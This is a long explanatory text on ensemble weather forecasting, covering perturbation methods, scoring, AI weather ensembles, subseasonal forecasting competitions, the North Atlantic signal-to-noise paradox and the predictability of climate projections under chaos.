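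In November 1985 the UK Met Office began to issue probabilities for the next 30 days from seven forecasts started 12 hours apart. Daily weather forecasting followed in 1992. ECMWF completed its first operational ensemble, with 33 members, on 24 November, according to *Twenty-five years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* (2016). The US National Meteorological Center (NMC) started its own on 7 December. Weather centres now work through the same five steps for every ensemble:

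1. Estimate the present state from a short forecast and new observations.
2. Make small changes, called perturbations, to that estimate, about as large as its likely error.
3. Run the model from each changed state.
4. Correct the results for errors that the model has made repeatedly in the past.
5. Compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Estimating the starting state

Observations alone cannot provide the starting state, because they contain errors and leave large gaps. Forecasters combine them with a forecast made a few hours earlier, a process called data assimilation. For one variable, the best estimate x is a weighted average of the forecast f and the observation y:

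x = f + K(y − f), where K = s_f² / (s_f² + s_o²)

Here s_f is the typical error of the forecast and s_o is that of the observation. Suppose the forecast temperature is 12°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 15°C, with a typical error of 1 degree. Then K is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the estimate is 12 + 0.8 × 3 = 14.4°C. The estimate's typical error is s_f√(1 − K), or 0.89 degrees, which is smaller than that of either the forecast or the thermometer.

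On a day when the atmosphere is less predictable, the short forecast might have a typical error of 3 degrees, which raises K to 0.9 and the estimate to 14.7°C. The right weight therefore changes from day to day. An ensemble of short forecasts can supply it, because the spread of those forecasts is an estimate of s_f. The Canadian weather service has run its assimilation this way since 1995.

A real system does the same for millions of variables. It also uses the covariances between them, so a pressure reading can correct the estimate of the wind nearby. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, searches for the starting state whose short forecast best fits all the observations made over several hours.

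### Choosing the perturbations

The simplest perturbation is random noise at every point. ECMWF tried this in the 1980s, but the ensemble members stayed too similar to be useful (Buizza and Richardson, 2017, *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF*). Independent noise at each point consists mostly of very small patterns, which weather models smooth away. Tony Hollingsworth, ECMWF's head of research, found that the noise died out exponentially.

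Even without this smoothing, few random patterns grow quickly. Suppose perturbations grow quickly in 100 of a million independent directions. On average, a random perturbation then has a ten-thousandth of its energy in those directions, so that part is about a hundredth of the perturbation's size. It must double almost seven times to reach the perturbation's initial size.

*Ensemble Forecasting at NMC and the Breeding Method* (Toth and Kalnay, 1995) describes the American way of perturbing an ensemble. As in the two-run method of measuring a Lyapunov exponent, forecasters compare runs with and without a small perturbation and repeatedly shrink the difference back to its original size, in this case once a day. But they add the pattern of the difference, called a bred vector, to each new day's starting state and use it to perturb the ensemble. After three or four days, the decaying parts have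 disappeared and the pattern grows about 1.6-fold a day, doubling in about a day and a half.

The result of breeding depends on how small forecasters make the difference between the two runs. When Toth and Kalnay shrank it to less than 0.1 per cent of the atmosphere's natural variability, it grew more than fivefold a day, because thunderclouds dominated it. Such errors stop growing long before they reach the size of real errors in the starting state, which Toth and Kalnay put at 5 to 10 per cent of that variability. Breeding with differences of a realistic size picks out weather systems instead.

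Breeding takes almost no computing beyond the forecasts themselves, and it resembles the way real errors develop. Assimilation also carries errors forward in a short forecast, where the growing ones come to dominate, and then uses new observations to shrink them. But separate breeding cycles often produce similar patterns. Toth and Kalnay found this over roughly half the globe, so extra members add less information than they would if their patterns were independent.

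ECMWF chose singular vectors, the patterns that grow most over a fixed period, which was 36 hours at first and later 48. A pattern can grow quickly even when it consists of parts that shrink. For example, two patterns, A and B, might each have size 1 and be so alike that their difference has size 0.2. In a day, A shrinks to 90 per cent of its size and B to 30 per cent. The perturbation 5A − 5B starts with size 1, because the two parts almost cancel. A day later it is 4.5A − 1.5B, which has size about 3. Winds that vary with height or from place to place produce pairs of patterns like these.

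Forecasters find the singular vectors by repeatedly running a linearised model forwards and its counterpart, the adjoint, backwards. Du estimates that calculating 50 singular vectors takes about as much computing as 300 runs of a 48-hour forecast, so centres calculate them on a much coarser grid.

Toth and Kalnay doubted that real errors look like singular vectors, since assimilation has no mechanism that favours them. They also pointed out that perturbing the forecast in a direction where it has no error makes the ensemble average worse. Singular vectors depend on how the forecaster measures the size of a perturbation. Palmer considers this an advantage because there is a natural measure, the likely error of the starting state. He objects to breeding because it shrinks patterns of every size equally, whereas observations remove large-scale errors and leave small-scale ones.

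ECMWF's tests give practical reasons to use singular vectors. In 2016 the spread of its ensemble matched its errors well, while the American and British ensembles, which did not use singular vectors, had too little spread. The systems also differed in other ways, so a 2017 test is better evidence. When ECMWF removed the singular vectors from its own ensemble, the spread became much too small. Palmer helped to develop the method, and the test does not show that real errors have this form. Singular vectors may partly compensate for errors that grow too slowly in the model.

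An ensemble of data assimilations relies less on theories about which errors grow. Forecasters run the whole assimilation many times, each time randomly altering the observations by about their typical error. In the temperature example, they would shift the thermometer reading by about 1 degree and the short forecast by about 2. The estimates would then have a spread of √(0.8² + 0.4²), or 0.89 degrees, which matches the error calculated above. The method takes a lot of computing power and depends on realistic estimates of the errors in the observations and the model. The Canadian ensemble has used it since 1995. ECMWF has run one since 2008, and adding it to the singular vectors improved forecasts at short range and throughout the tropics.

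### Adding random terms to the model

When ECMWF perturbed only the starting state, its ensemble had too little spread by day 7 outside the tropics and far too little by day 3 within them. Larger initial perturbations would have corrected the spread at day 7 but made it too large in the first days. The ensemble also needed to represent model error, which adds uncertainty throughout the run.

Much of this error comes from clouds, turbulence and other processes too small for the grid. Models represent their average effect with formulas, called parameterizations, but the same large-scale weather can contain many different arrangements of clouds. Palmer and his colleague Martin Miller therefore multiplied the combined effect of these formulas by a random factor:

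rate of change = D + (1 + r)P

D is the part the model calculates directly from the equations of motion, P is the total from the parameterizations, and r is a random number that varies over space and time. If the parameterizations warm a box of air by 2 degrees a day and r is 0.3, that member uses 2.6 degrees instead.

The Canadian ensemble already represented model error by giving members different settings, and the Met Office was varying the constants in the formulas for its climate ensembles. Palmer thought changing the constants could not represent errors in the form of the formulas. Miller worried that changing one process alone would upset its balance with the others. ECMWF's change log lists the random terms as starting in October 1998, though most accounts give 1999, when the paper describing them appeared. Palmer reports that a later version of the terms extended useful probability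 forecasts in the tropics by about four days.

Random terms can also change how a model behaves on average. When Palmer adds noise to the 1963 Lorenz system, the trajectory stays longer in each lobe, because the noise disrupts the few routes between the lobes.

### Running, correcting and reading the members

By 2017 ECMWF was running a 51-member ensemble twice a day, forecasting 15 days ahead. Buizza and Richardson report that increasing the number of members from 10 to about 50 clearly improves forecasts, and that adding more helps mainly with rare events. If an event has a true probability of 1 per cent, a perfect 50-member ensemble will have no member showing it 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). Even at a true probability of 10 per cent, the share of members showing the event will typically vary between about 6 and 14 per cent by chance.

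Forecasters then correct the members using re-forecasts, which are runs of the same model for past dates whose weather they already know. ECMWF's re-forecasts covered the previous 20 years. If the day-7 re-forecasts for a city in late July average 1.5 degrees too cold, forecasters can add 1.5 degrees to today's day-7 forecast. Similarly, they can widen the ensemble if its past spread was too small.

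Most users see only a probability, such as a 60 per cent chance of rain when 30 of 50 members have rain. Forecasters can also group similar members into scenarios. On 27 July 2017 ECMWF's software divided its 51 members into groups of 31, 11 and 9, based on the weather they forecast over Europe a few days ahead. The groups differed elsewhere but all had low pressure over south-eastern Europe. A forecaster in Istanbul could therefore be fairly confident of unsettled weather, even though the forecast for Europe as a whole was uncertain.

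Choosing the member that looks best so far is a poor strategy, even in a perfect ensemble. In *Ensemble prediction*, Palmer, Buizza and colleagues (2006) calculated that a member would be closer to the truth than the unperturbed forecast 35 per cent of the time for the temperature in one place, but only 7 per cent of the time for ten independent quantities together. A member that is right about London may well be wrong about Washington.

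### Judging an ensemble

One forecast cannot show whether a probability was right, so forecasters judge an ensemble over many days. In a perfect ensemble, the actual outcome behaves like one more member. The spread, which is the typical distance of the members from their average, should therefore equal the typical error of that average over a season. If the spread is 1.5 degrees and the error is 2, the ensemble is overconfident.

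An ensemble could pass this test with the same spread every day, which would not help users judge which days' forecasts to trust. Forecasters should therefore also check that errors are small when the spread is small. Making individual members more accurate does not fix overconfidence. When Palmer, Buizza and colleagues shrank the starting perturbations by 30 to 50 per cent, single members became more accurate on average, but the ensemble's probabilities got worse.

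Reliability means that forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. It should rain on about 80 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 80 per cent. Climatology, which gives the long-run frequency every day, is also reliable. A good ensemble must therefore be sharp as well, giving probabilities as close to 0 or 100 per cent as it can without losing reliability.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, rewards both qualities in a single number, and lower is better. For an ensemble with members x and an observed value y:

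CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

The second average covers every pair of members, including each member paired with itself. For a single forecast that average is zero, so the score is the error. The table gives the scores of three rainfall forecasts, all centred on 13 millimetres.

| Forecast (mm) | Score if 13 mm falls | Score if 16 mm falls |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 12, 13, 14 | 0.22 | 2.56 |
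| 10, 12, 17 | 1.11 | 2.11 |

The widest ensemble scores best when the forecast centre is wrong and worst when it is right. If the two outcomes were equally common, the middle forecast would have the lowest average score, and so the best, at 1.39, compared with 1.50 for the single forecast and 1.61 for the widest ensemble. Forecasters usually compare the score with that of climatology. By this measure, ECMWF's five-day ensemble forecasts of large weather patterns in 2017 were as good as its three-day forecasts in 2001.

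### Acting on a probability

Suppose protecting a warehouse costs 20,000 and prevents a flood loss of 100,000. If the probability of a flood is p, doing nothing costs 100,000 × p on average, so protection is cheaper when p exceeds 20,000/100,000, or 20 per cent. With a 51-member ensemble, the owner should act when at least 11 members show the flood. If protection prevented only 80,000 of the loss, the threshold would be 25 per cent.

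Suppose an ensemble gives a 5 per cent chance of a flood on 80 occasions and a 40 per cent chance on another 20. If it is reliable, there will be about four floods in the first group and about eight in the second.

| Policy | Total cost over 100 occasions |
|---|---|
| Always protect | 2,000,000 |
| Never protect | 1,200,000 |
| Protect when the probability exceeds 20 per cent | 800,000 |
| Protect only before actual floods | 240,000 |

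Without a forecast, the owner's best policy is never to protect. The ensemble saves 400,000 of the 960,000 that perfect foresight would save, so its potential economic value is 0.42. That value depends on the user as well as the forecast. Palmer, Buizza and colleagues found that a single six-day rain forecast was useless to people whose cost of protecting was very small or very large relative to the loss it would prevent, while the ensemble helped a wider range of users.

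The threshold works only if the probabilities are reliable. If floods follow 40 per cent of the forecasts that give a 15 per cent chance of flooding, the owner should act on those forecasts too, even though they fall below the threshold. This is one reason to correct an ensemble before using it. Disaster relief agencies now use the same method. They agree on a threshold in advance and send supplies before the event when the forecast passes it.

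### Combining ensembles from different centres

The members of one centre's ensemble usually share most of the faults of that centre's model. An ensemble that combines several centres' forecasts can vary the model as well as the starting state and settings. TIGGE, the THORPEX Interactive Grand Global Ensemble, is an archive of ensemble forecasts from many centres. It was one of the main products of THORPEX, a ten-year international research programme that aimed to speed up improvements in forecasts of high-impact weather from one day to two weeks ahead.

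Researchers use TIGGE to compare different centres' forecasts of the same weather and to test whether combining them helps. Du reports that combining models works very well in practice, reducing the error of the average forecast and increasing the spread. But he calls the approach ad hoc, and the share of models that agree is not a true probability, because the models are not a random sample of all possible models.

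### AI ensembles

AI ensembles usually produce their members by using random numbers in the network. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, starts with a field of random noise and refines it into a weather state 12 hours ahead that is consistent with the two previous states. Each new draw of noise gives another member. ECMWF's AIFS-ENS, in operation since July 2025, adds noise within the network at each six-hour step. ECMWF trained it on a version of the CRPS because training on squared error smooths the forecasts.

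Chen and colleagues compared 50-member forecasts from GenCast, AIFS-ENS and two other AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from the TIGGE archive. For patterns about 4,000 kilometres across or larger, the AI ensembles' spread came close to that of the physics-based one within about 12 hours and then grew at a similar rate. This is encouraging for forecasts of large weather patterns, but the test covered only one date and did not measure accuracy.

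The three models without physics equations also had realistic amounts of energy in motions of each size, but did not reproduce the transfer of energy from small motions to large ones. In GenCast and AIFS-ENS, energy built up at the smallest scales. A model can have a good CRPS despite such faults, because the score is calculated separately for each place. This matters for floods, which depend on how much rain falls across a whole river basin at once.

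Older AI models that make only single forecasts are harder to turn into ensembles. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Bülte and colleagues perturbed Pangu-Weather's starting states in three ways, one based on ECMWF's perturbations. All three produced ensembles with too little spread.

Trained AI models are 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, so centres can run far more members. With 1,000 members, a perfect ensemble would almost never miss an event that has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and the share of members showing it would typically be between 0.7 and 1.3 per cent. But more members reduce only the sampling error. If an AI model makes extreme storms too rare, a larger ensemble will still underestimate their probability.

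## Forecasting averages from weeks to a decade ahead

After two to three weeks, the members of a mid-latitude ensemble forecast differ about as much as the weather on the same date in different years. From then on, forecasters predict averages over a week, a season or several years, and usually give only the odds that the average will be above or below normal. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes a forecast that ECMWF started on 29 November 2026 for the week of 21 to 28 December. It leaned towards temperatures about 1°C above normal in most of Europe, but it could not show which days of that week would be mild in Paris.

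The odds shift because slowly changing conditions beneath the atmosphere, such as ocean temperature, affect it. The top two and a half metres of the sea need as much heat to warm by a degree as all the air above them. A patch of ocean that is unusually warm in December will therefore probably still be warm in February, even if storms cross it in between. The ocean's temperature acts on the atmosphere much like an outside condition, so these forecasts resemble Lorenz's second kind of prediction, although the forecaster still has to measure the ocean at the start.

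### Signal and noise

Forecasters call the part of an average that slow influences determine the signal, and the part that comes from chaotic weather the noise. If their variances are σ_s² and σ_n², then:

signal-to-noise ratio = σ_s² / σ_n²

potential predictability = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_n²)

Potential predictability is the share of the variation that a perfect forecaster could predict. Its square root is the highest possible correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

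Suppose slow influences typically raise or lower a town's temperature by 1 degree for a whole winter. Daily weather typically adds 4 degrees of noise, and a new, independent spell of weather begins roughly every five days. Averaging over several spells shrinks the noise but not the 1-degree shift.

| Target | Typical noise (degrees) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Potential predictability | Highest correlation |
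|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 4.0 | 0.06 | 6% | 0.24 |
| One week | 3.4 | 0.09 | 8% | 0.28 |
| One month | 1.6 | 0.38 | 27% | 0.52 |
| Three months | 0.9 | 1.13 | 53% | 0.73 |

In a winter when the signal is +1 degree, any given day has a 60 per cent chance of being warmer than normal, and the winter as a whole has an 86 per cent chance.

Meteorologists call weeks two to six the "predictability desert", partly because a weekly average is hardly more predictable than a single day. The rest of the reason, according to Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) in *AIFS-SUBS*, is that by then most information about the starting state of the atmosphere has gone and the influence of the ocean and land is still weak. Forecasts in this range are more skilful at some times than at others. If the signal in the example reached 3 degrees for one week, that week would have an 81 per cent chance of being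 warmer than normal.

The signal-to-noise ratio reflects only shifts in the average. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) defines it with forecast scores instead of variances, so that it can also reflect predictable changes in the spread. A more serious difficulty is that each winter happens only once, so nobody can separate its signal from its noise. Researchers therefore estimate both from ensembles, treating the year-to-year variation of the ensemble average as signal and the scatter of the members as noise. The resulting ratio describes the model, and the real atmosphere may be more or less predictable than that.

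### Where the skill comes from

El Niño is the strongest influence on seasonal forecasts. Every two to seven years the trade winds weaken and the surface of the central and eastern tropical Pacific warms, often by a degree or more, for most of a year. The heaviest tropical rain moves east with the warm water, and the heat it releases disturbs distant jet streams. Indonesia and eastern Australia tend to be dry, and the southern United States tends to have a wet winter. Forecasters can usually predict an El Niño about six to nine months ahead, sometimes longer. Forecasts that start in early northern spring are less accurate, because small disturbances can then more easily push the Pacific toward warming or cooling.

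The Madden–Julian oscillation (MJO) is a region of cloud and rain that forms over the Indian Ocean and moves slowly east through the tropics, returning about every 30 to 60 days. It changes where tropical cyclones form and can alter weather in the mid-latitudes a week or two later. Current models predict it three to five weeks ahead.

In winter a ring of strong westerly winds, the polar vortex, circles the Arctic in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. About every other winter it breaks down within days, and the air there warms by tens of degrees. The effect spreads down over the following weeks, often bringing cold, dry weather to northern Europe and mild, wet weather to southern Europe, and can last up to two months. Forecasters can rarely predict the breakdown more than about two weeks ahead. Its effects at the surface also vary. In the two sets of forecasts that Schloer and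 colleagues compared, only about half of the simulated breakdowns had a strong surface effect.

Soil moisture matters mainly in summer. Sunlight on wet ground mostly evaporates water, while on dry ground it heats the air, so a dry spring raises the odds of a hot month. Unusually wet or dry soil stays that way for one to two months, and the effect is largest in regions between wet and dry climates.

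For forecasts several years ahead, almost all the useful information in the initial conditions comes from the ocean. Deep water and large currents, especially in the North Atlantic, can keep a region warm or cool for most of a decade. The steady rise in greenhouse gases also causes warming, which forecasters can predict without measuring the present state of the ocean.

### The programmes

The World Meteorological Organization's research programmes ran the Subseasonal-to-Seasonal (S2S) project from 2013 to 2023. Its main product is a database of forecasts up to about two months ahead from around a dozen centres, with re-forecasts of past years. Re-forecasts matter even more at this range than in daily forecasting, because a model drifts towards its own climate over several weeks, often by more than the signal being forecast. *S2S-JEPA* (2026) tests an AI model against ECMWF's forecasts in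 the database, using 101-member forecasts and 11-member re-forecasts of the previous 20 years.

More than a dozen centres produce global seasonal forecasts every month. ECMWF's fifth seasonal system, introduced in 2017, used a model that included the ocean to run an ensemble of 51 forecasts seven months ahead. The European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service combines ECMWF's forecasts with those of other centres.

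The Decadal Climate Prediction Project sets common experiments for forecasts up to ten years ahead. Each modelling centre starts about ten runs from the observed state of the ocean for every year since 1960. It compares them with runs of the same model that use the same greenhouse gases but don't start from the observed ocean. Both sets of runs predict a warmer decade, so only the difference between them shows how much knowing the starting state improves the forecast. For temperature, the improvement is largest in the North Atlantic and small over much of the land.

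ECMWF's AI Weather Quest is a real-time forecasting competition that began in August 2025. Each week, teams forecast temperature, air pressure and precipitation, averaged over days 19–25 and 26–32. They divide the range of past outcomes into fifths and give a probability for each. Climatology gives each fifth a probability of 20 per cent. The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) is 0 for a forecast that scores the same as climatology and 1 for a perfect one.

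Scores at this range are small even for good forecasts. If a forecaster gives the five categories, from coldest to warmest, odds of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent, and those odds are exactly right, the expected score is only 0.08. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models beat climatology at both lead times in autumn 2025, and seven did the following winter. The number kept rising, but ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes much of the increase to new entrants, since the number of established models with positive scores stayed fairly stable.

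### Correcting a model's repeated errors

Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues published probabilistic bias correction, the method behind the most successful entry, in Nature in October 2026. It uses machine learning to correct an existing model's recurring errors. The model's forecasts may, for example, be too cold over one region three weeks ahead, or overconfident over another. According to slides from ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025), the method's inputs are the model's forecast, recent observations and the climatological fifths. It learns a correction for each place and lead time, and adapts the period of past data it learns from.

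The method grew out of *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022), which corrected single forecasts for the contiguous United States. That version improved the skill of ECMWF's temperature forecasts by 60–90 per cent (over baseline skill of 0.18–0.25) and of its precipitation forecasts by 40–69 per cent (over baseline skill of 0.11–0.15). The new version corrects forecast probabilities.

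In the Quest, the team competed as MicroEnsemble with a system named MicroDuet, which applies the correction to ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. It ranked first at both lead times in autumn and winter. Talib and colleagues, who work at ECMWF and so were judging a rival to their own model, found that MicroDuet beat that model significantly for every variable and lead time. MicroEnsemble's *AI Weather Quest* reports that MicroDuet had twice the skill of ECMWF's forecasts after the usual correction. To double a score of 0.08, the forecaster in the example would have to change the probabilities to something like 8, 12, 18, 25 and 37 per cent, and they would still have to be accurate. Such a forecast is valuable to an energy company that makes many of these decisions, but it leaves a 20 per cent chance of a week in the two coldest categories.

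Winn (2026), in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, reports that the corrected forecasts beat climatology at two to six weeks for the first time. That claim is too strong for weeks three and four, since several other entries in the Quest also beat climatology. The Quest did not test weeks five and six.

MicroDuet also contains a neural network, PoET, that reworks the whole ensemble. In the team's tests on 2024 forecasts, PoET by itself scored 0.19 for temperature in days 19–25, against −0.08 for ECMWF's uncorrected forecasts. The team also entered the two components separately in the Quest, PoET as Huracan and the bias correction as StillLearning, so StillLearning's scores measure the bias correction alone.

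Two good seasons are not enough to show that MicroDuet's lead will last. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists three other teams as the top scorers that presented their work after the spring season. According to the advisory board's summary, forecasts did particularly well during the El Niño–La Niña event under way in 2026, so scores may fall in a year without such an event.

Some of the temperature skill may also come from global warming. The Quest defines its fifths using the previous 20 years. Suppose a place in the tropics has warmed by 0.37 degrees since the middle of that period, and its weekly averages typically vary by 0.8 degrees. About 35 per cent of weeks would now fall in the old warmest fifth, and someone who issued the new odds for each fifth every week, without looking at the weather, would score 0.11. *S2S-JEPA* removes the temperature trend from forecasts and observations for this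 reason. The trend inflates any model's advantage over climatology, but it does less to explain why MicroDuet beat ECMWF's model, which was forecasting the same warmer weeks.

### Why this leaves Lorenz's limit standing

Paul (2026) wrote in Popular Science that the method "challenges 50 years of chaos theory" (*New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*). Judah Cohen of MIT, a co-author of the paper, encouraged that reading. He told Winn that he never completely believed in the two-week limit, because the atmosphere keeps returning to the same few patterns and one tends to lead to the next.

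Cohen's observation is compatible with chaos, since the 1963 Lorenz system also keeps returning to the same two lobes. The two-week limit applies to forecasts of the atmosphere's state on a particular day, while MicroDuet predicts how likely a whole week is to fall into each of five broad categories. It does this by removing model error from forecasts whose starting states are no more accurate than before, so its performance is not evidence about how fast small initial errors grow.

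The work undermines the looser belief, which Cohen says held the field back, that no useful forecast is possible beyond two weeks. Challenging the limit itself would require a method that could repeatedly predict, four weeks ahead, the day a front will pass.

### AIFS-SUBS

On 4 December 2026 ECMWF announced that it was running an AI model built for this range, AIFS-SUBS, in experimental real time. It is a version of AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble, with three main changes. It moves forward one day at a time instead of six hours, so it reaches the end of week six in 42 steps instead of 168 and has fewer chances to add errors. It covers more of the stratosphere, to simulate breakdowns of the polar vortex. It also predicts the heat radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere, which reveals the tall, cold clouds of the MJO.

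Schloer and colleagues tested the model on the years 2007 to 2011, which they had kept out of its training data. In weeks two to six of the forecast, it matched the probabilistic skill of ECMWF's physics-based model overall, with smaller systematic errors. It predicted the cloud part of the MJO usefully for 33 days, against 25 for the physics-based model. But on the full MJO index, which also includes winds, it had no significant advantage in the probability score after day 12. The five test years also contain few independent MJO episodes.

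Its stratospheric forecasts are also promising, but the evidence is similarly thin. In a forecast from 13 January 2009, half of the AI model's ensemble members predicted that month's breakdown of the polar vortex, while none of the physics-based members did. According to Snell, 45 members of AIFS-SUBS also predicted a breakdown on 10 November 2026, 17 days ahead.

The model has no ocean or land component that changes during the forecast, although these parts of the system have the longest memory. This may be why its tropical temperature forecasts were notably worse than the physics-based ones in weeks five and six. Schloer and colleagues expect that adding an ocean and land surface will help most in the tropics and over land. They also want larger ensembles of around 1,000 members, which are practical because a run uses about 200 times less energy, partly because of the model's coarser grid.

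### The signal-to-noise paradox

Larger ensembles would be especially useful if a puzzling result about the North Atlantic is right. The North Atlantic Oscillation is the variation in the air pressure difference between Iceland and the Azores. A large difference brings mild, wet winters to northern Europe, and a small one brings cold winters. In 2014 Adam Scaife and colleagues at the UK Met Office reported that the average of 24 forecasts had a correlation of 0.62 with the observed oscillation over 20 winters. However, that average matched the real winters much better than it matched the individual forecasts.

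In a reliable ensemble, the real outcome behaves like one more member, so the ensemble average should predict reality and a member left out of the average equally well. *A hypothesis on ergodicity and the signal-to-noise paradox* (2023) describes the paradox as a model that "predicts reality better than it predicts itself".

Researchers use the ratio of predictable components to measure how far a model underestimates the predictable signal. For a very large ensemble, this is the ensemble average's correlation with reality divided by its correlation with single members. *Signal and noise in regime systems* (2019) notes that an ideal model would have a ratio of 1. If the two correlations are 0.6 and 0.3, the ratio is 2, and the signal makes up at least 36 per cent of the variance in the real world but only 9 per cent in the model. Forecasters need many members to detect such a weak signal.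 With the same figures, an average of 10 members would have a correlation of only 0.42 with reality, and an average of 100 members would have 0.57. The forecaster would also have to enlarge the predicted departure from normal, because the model makes it too small.

The effect appears to be larger for longer averages. In 2020, Doug Smith and colleagues pooled 169 decadal runs from many models and found that the predictable North Atlantic signal in the models was about ten times too weak.

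One proposed cause is the way storms interact with the jet stream. Storms follow the jet and push it further in the direction it has already moved. Steven Hardiman and colleagues argued in 2022 that models make this feedback too weak. Researchers can test this explanation directly by measuring the feedback in models and in observations.

*Signal and noise in regime systems* offers another explanation. In this explanation, the oscillation has two preferred states, and slow influences make one more likely in a given winter. If the model's weather leaves each state too soon, its ensemble members mix the two, so their average shifts only slightly, though in the right direction. A simple statistical model based on this idea reproduces both the high skill and the weak signal.

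Chance may also explain part of the result. A correlation of 0.6 over 20 winters has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.8, so the true value could be 0.3. Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, warn researchers not to rely on such ratios without estimating the sampling uncertainty, which an earlier study of forecasts several weeks ahead had not done. However, Stefan Siegert and colleagues analysed the Met Office's seasonal forecasts in 2016 and concluded that both the high skill and the weak signal were statistically significant.

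The case for a real fault in the models is therefore stronger for seasons and decades than for weeks, and strongest around the North Atlantic. Methods are still changing. Averaging a small ensemble leaves some noise, which makes the signal look too large, and *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components* (November 2026) proposes an unbiased way to estimate the signal. If the fault is real, potential predictability calculated from these models is too low, and European winters are more predictable than the models imply. More data will come slowly, because each year adds one winter and re-forecasts of earlier decades have to start from much poorer ocean measurements.

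## Projecting the climate of a chaotic system

Climate projections for 2080 can seem odd when forecasters cannot predict the weather three weeks ahead. Skeptical Science's *Chaos theory and global warming* quotes a common form of this objection from Christopher Monckton, a British critic of climate science. He argues that Lorenz's 1963 paper ruled out accurate long-term prediction "by any method" and that the UN's climate panel admits the climate is chaotic.

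Lorenz's conclusion was about predicting the state of the atmosphere on a particular day, the first of the two kinds of prediction he later distinguished. A climate projection belongs to the second kind. It estimates the averages, ranges and frequencies of weather over a few decades, assuming that greenhouse gases follow a stated path. Giorgi (2005) notes that scientists usually avoid the word "prediction" because non-experts easily misunderstand it.

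### Why the starting day drops out

The Earth's average temperature depends on how much energy the planet gains and loses. It absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and, over time, radiates the same amount back to space. A body that radiates 240 watts per square metre has a temperature of 255 kelvin, or −18°C, and radiates about 3.8 watts more for each degree it warms. The Earth's surface is warmer than −18°C because greenhouse gases let much of the heat escape only from high, cold air.

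Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air reduces the outgoing radiation by about 3.9 watts per square metre. Each degree of warming increases it by about 3.8, so the planet has to warm by about 1 degree to restore the balance. Warmer air then holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, while ice melts and clouds change. With these feedbacks, the likely total is 2.5 to 4 degrees, according to *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research.

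This calculation does not use the weather on the starting day. Chaotic variations move heat between the ocean and the air and change the clouds, which can warm or cool the surface for years at a time. But a surface that is too warm for the energy balance generally loses more heat to space until the balance returns.

Chaotic systems can still have predictable statistics. In the logistic map, two sequences that started a millionth apart had nothing in common after 20 steps. But from almost any start, a long run averages 0.5, and about 20 per cent of its values lie above 0.9. If the rule changes from 4x(1 − x) to 3.9x(1 − x), no later value can exceed 0.975, whatever the start. Adding greenhouse gases to the air is similar to changing the 4 in the rule.

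The IPCC made this distinction in 2001, in a passage that is presumably the admission Monckton had in mind. *Balancing the need for finer scales and the need for ensembles* calls the climate a "coupled non-linear chaotic system" and concludes that nobody can predict its future states over the long term. The next sentence says that scientists can at most expect to predict the probability distribution of those states, by running ensembles.

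### One model, many starts

To estimate that distribution, researchers run a large ensemble, which uses one model, one emissions path and many slightly different starts. Kay, Deser and colleagues (2015), in *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project*, describe how they made one with 30 members:

1. Run the model for centuries with greenhouse gases at their 1850 level, until its surface climate stops drifting.
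2. Continue from there with the real changes in greenhouse gases, volcanic dust and other outside influences since 1850.
3. Copy the model's state on 1 January 1920 and, in almost every copy, change the air temperatures at random by about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees.
4. Run every copy to 2100 with identical outside influences, following a path of very high emissions after 2005.

A change of 10⁻¹⁴ degrees is about the size of the computer's rounding error. The change must double about 47 times to reach one degree. If errors double every 1.5 to 2 days, that takes ten to thirteen weeks, or less if the smallest errors grow faster. After that, each run has its own weather for the rest of the 180 years.

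The runs give similar results for the planet as a whole, which warms by about 5 degrees by 2100 in all of them, with a spread of only 0.4 degrees. They differ much more for single regions over a few decades. Between 1979 and 2012, winters on the US East Coast warmed by about 3 degrees in one run and cooled by about 3 degrees in another. Between 2013 and 2046, winters in part of Asia cool by 3 degrees in one run and warm by 6 in another.

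Regional trends still differ between runs over half a century. Deser, Phillips and colleagues (2010), in *Uncertainty in climate change projections*, analysed 40 runs of an older model from 2000 to 2060 under medium to high emissions. The runs started with the same ocean, land and sea ice conditions, but with atmospheres from different days in December 1999 and January 2000. Deser, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *Projecting North American Climate over the Next 50 Years*, calculated the trends in these runs from 2010 to 2060. The table gives the average change over the United States, excluding Alaska and Hawaii, in four of the runs.

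| Run | Total change | Forced response | Internal variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter temperature, run 16 (least warming) | +0.8°C | +2.1°C | −1.3°C |
| Winter temperature, run 22 (most warming) | +3.4°C | +2.1°C | +1.3°C |
| Summer rain, run 9 | −0.18 mm a day | +0.13 mm a day | −0.31 mm a day |
| Summer rain, run 27 | +0.44 mm a day | +0.13 mm a day | +0.31 mm a day |

The forced response is the change caused by outside influences, here mainly greenhouse gases, and it is the same in every run. Internal variability is the variation the system produces by itself. It changed the amount of winter warming about fourfold and determined whether the country's summers became wetter or drier.

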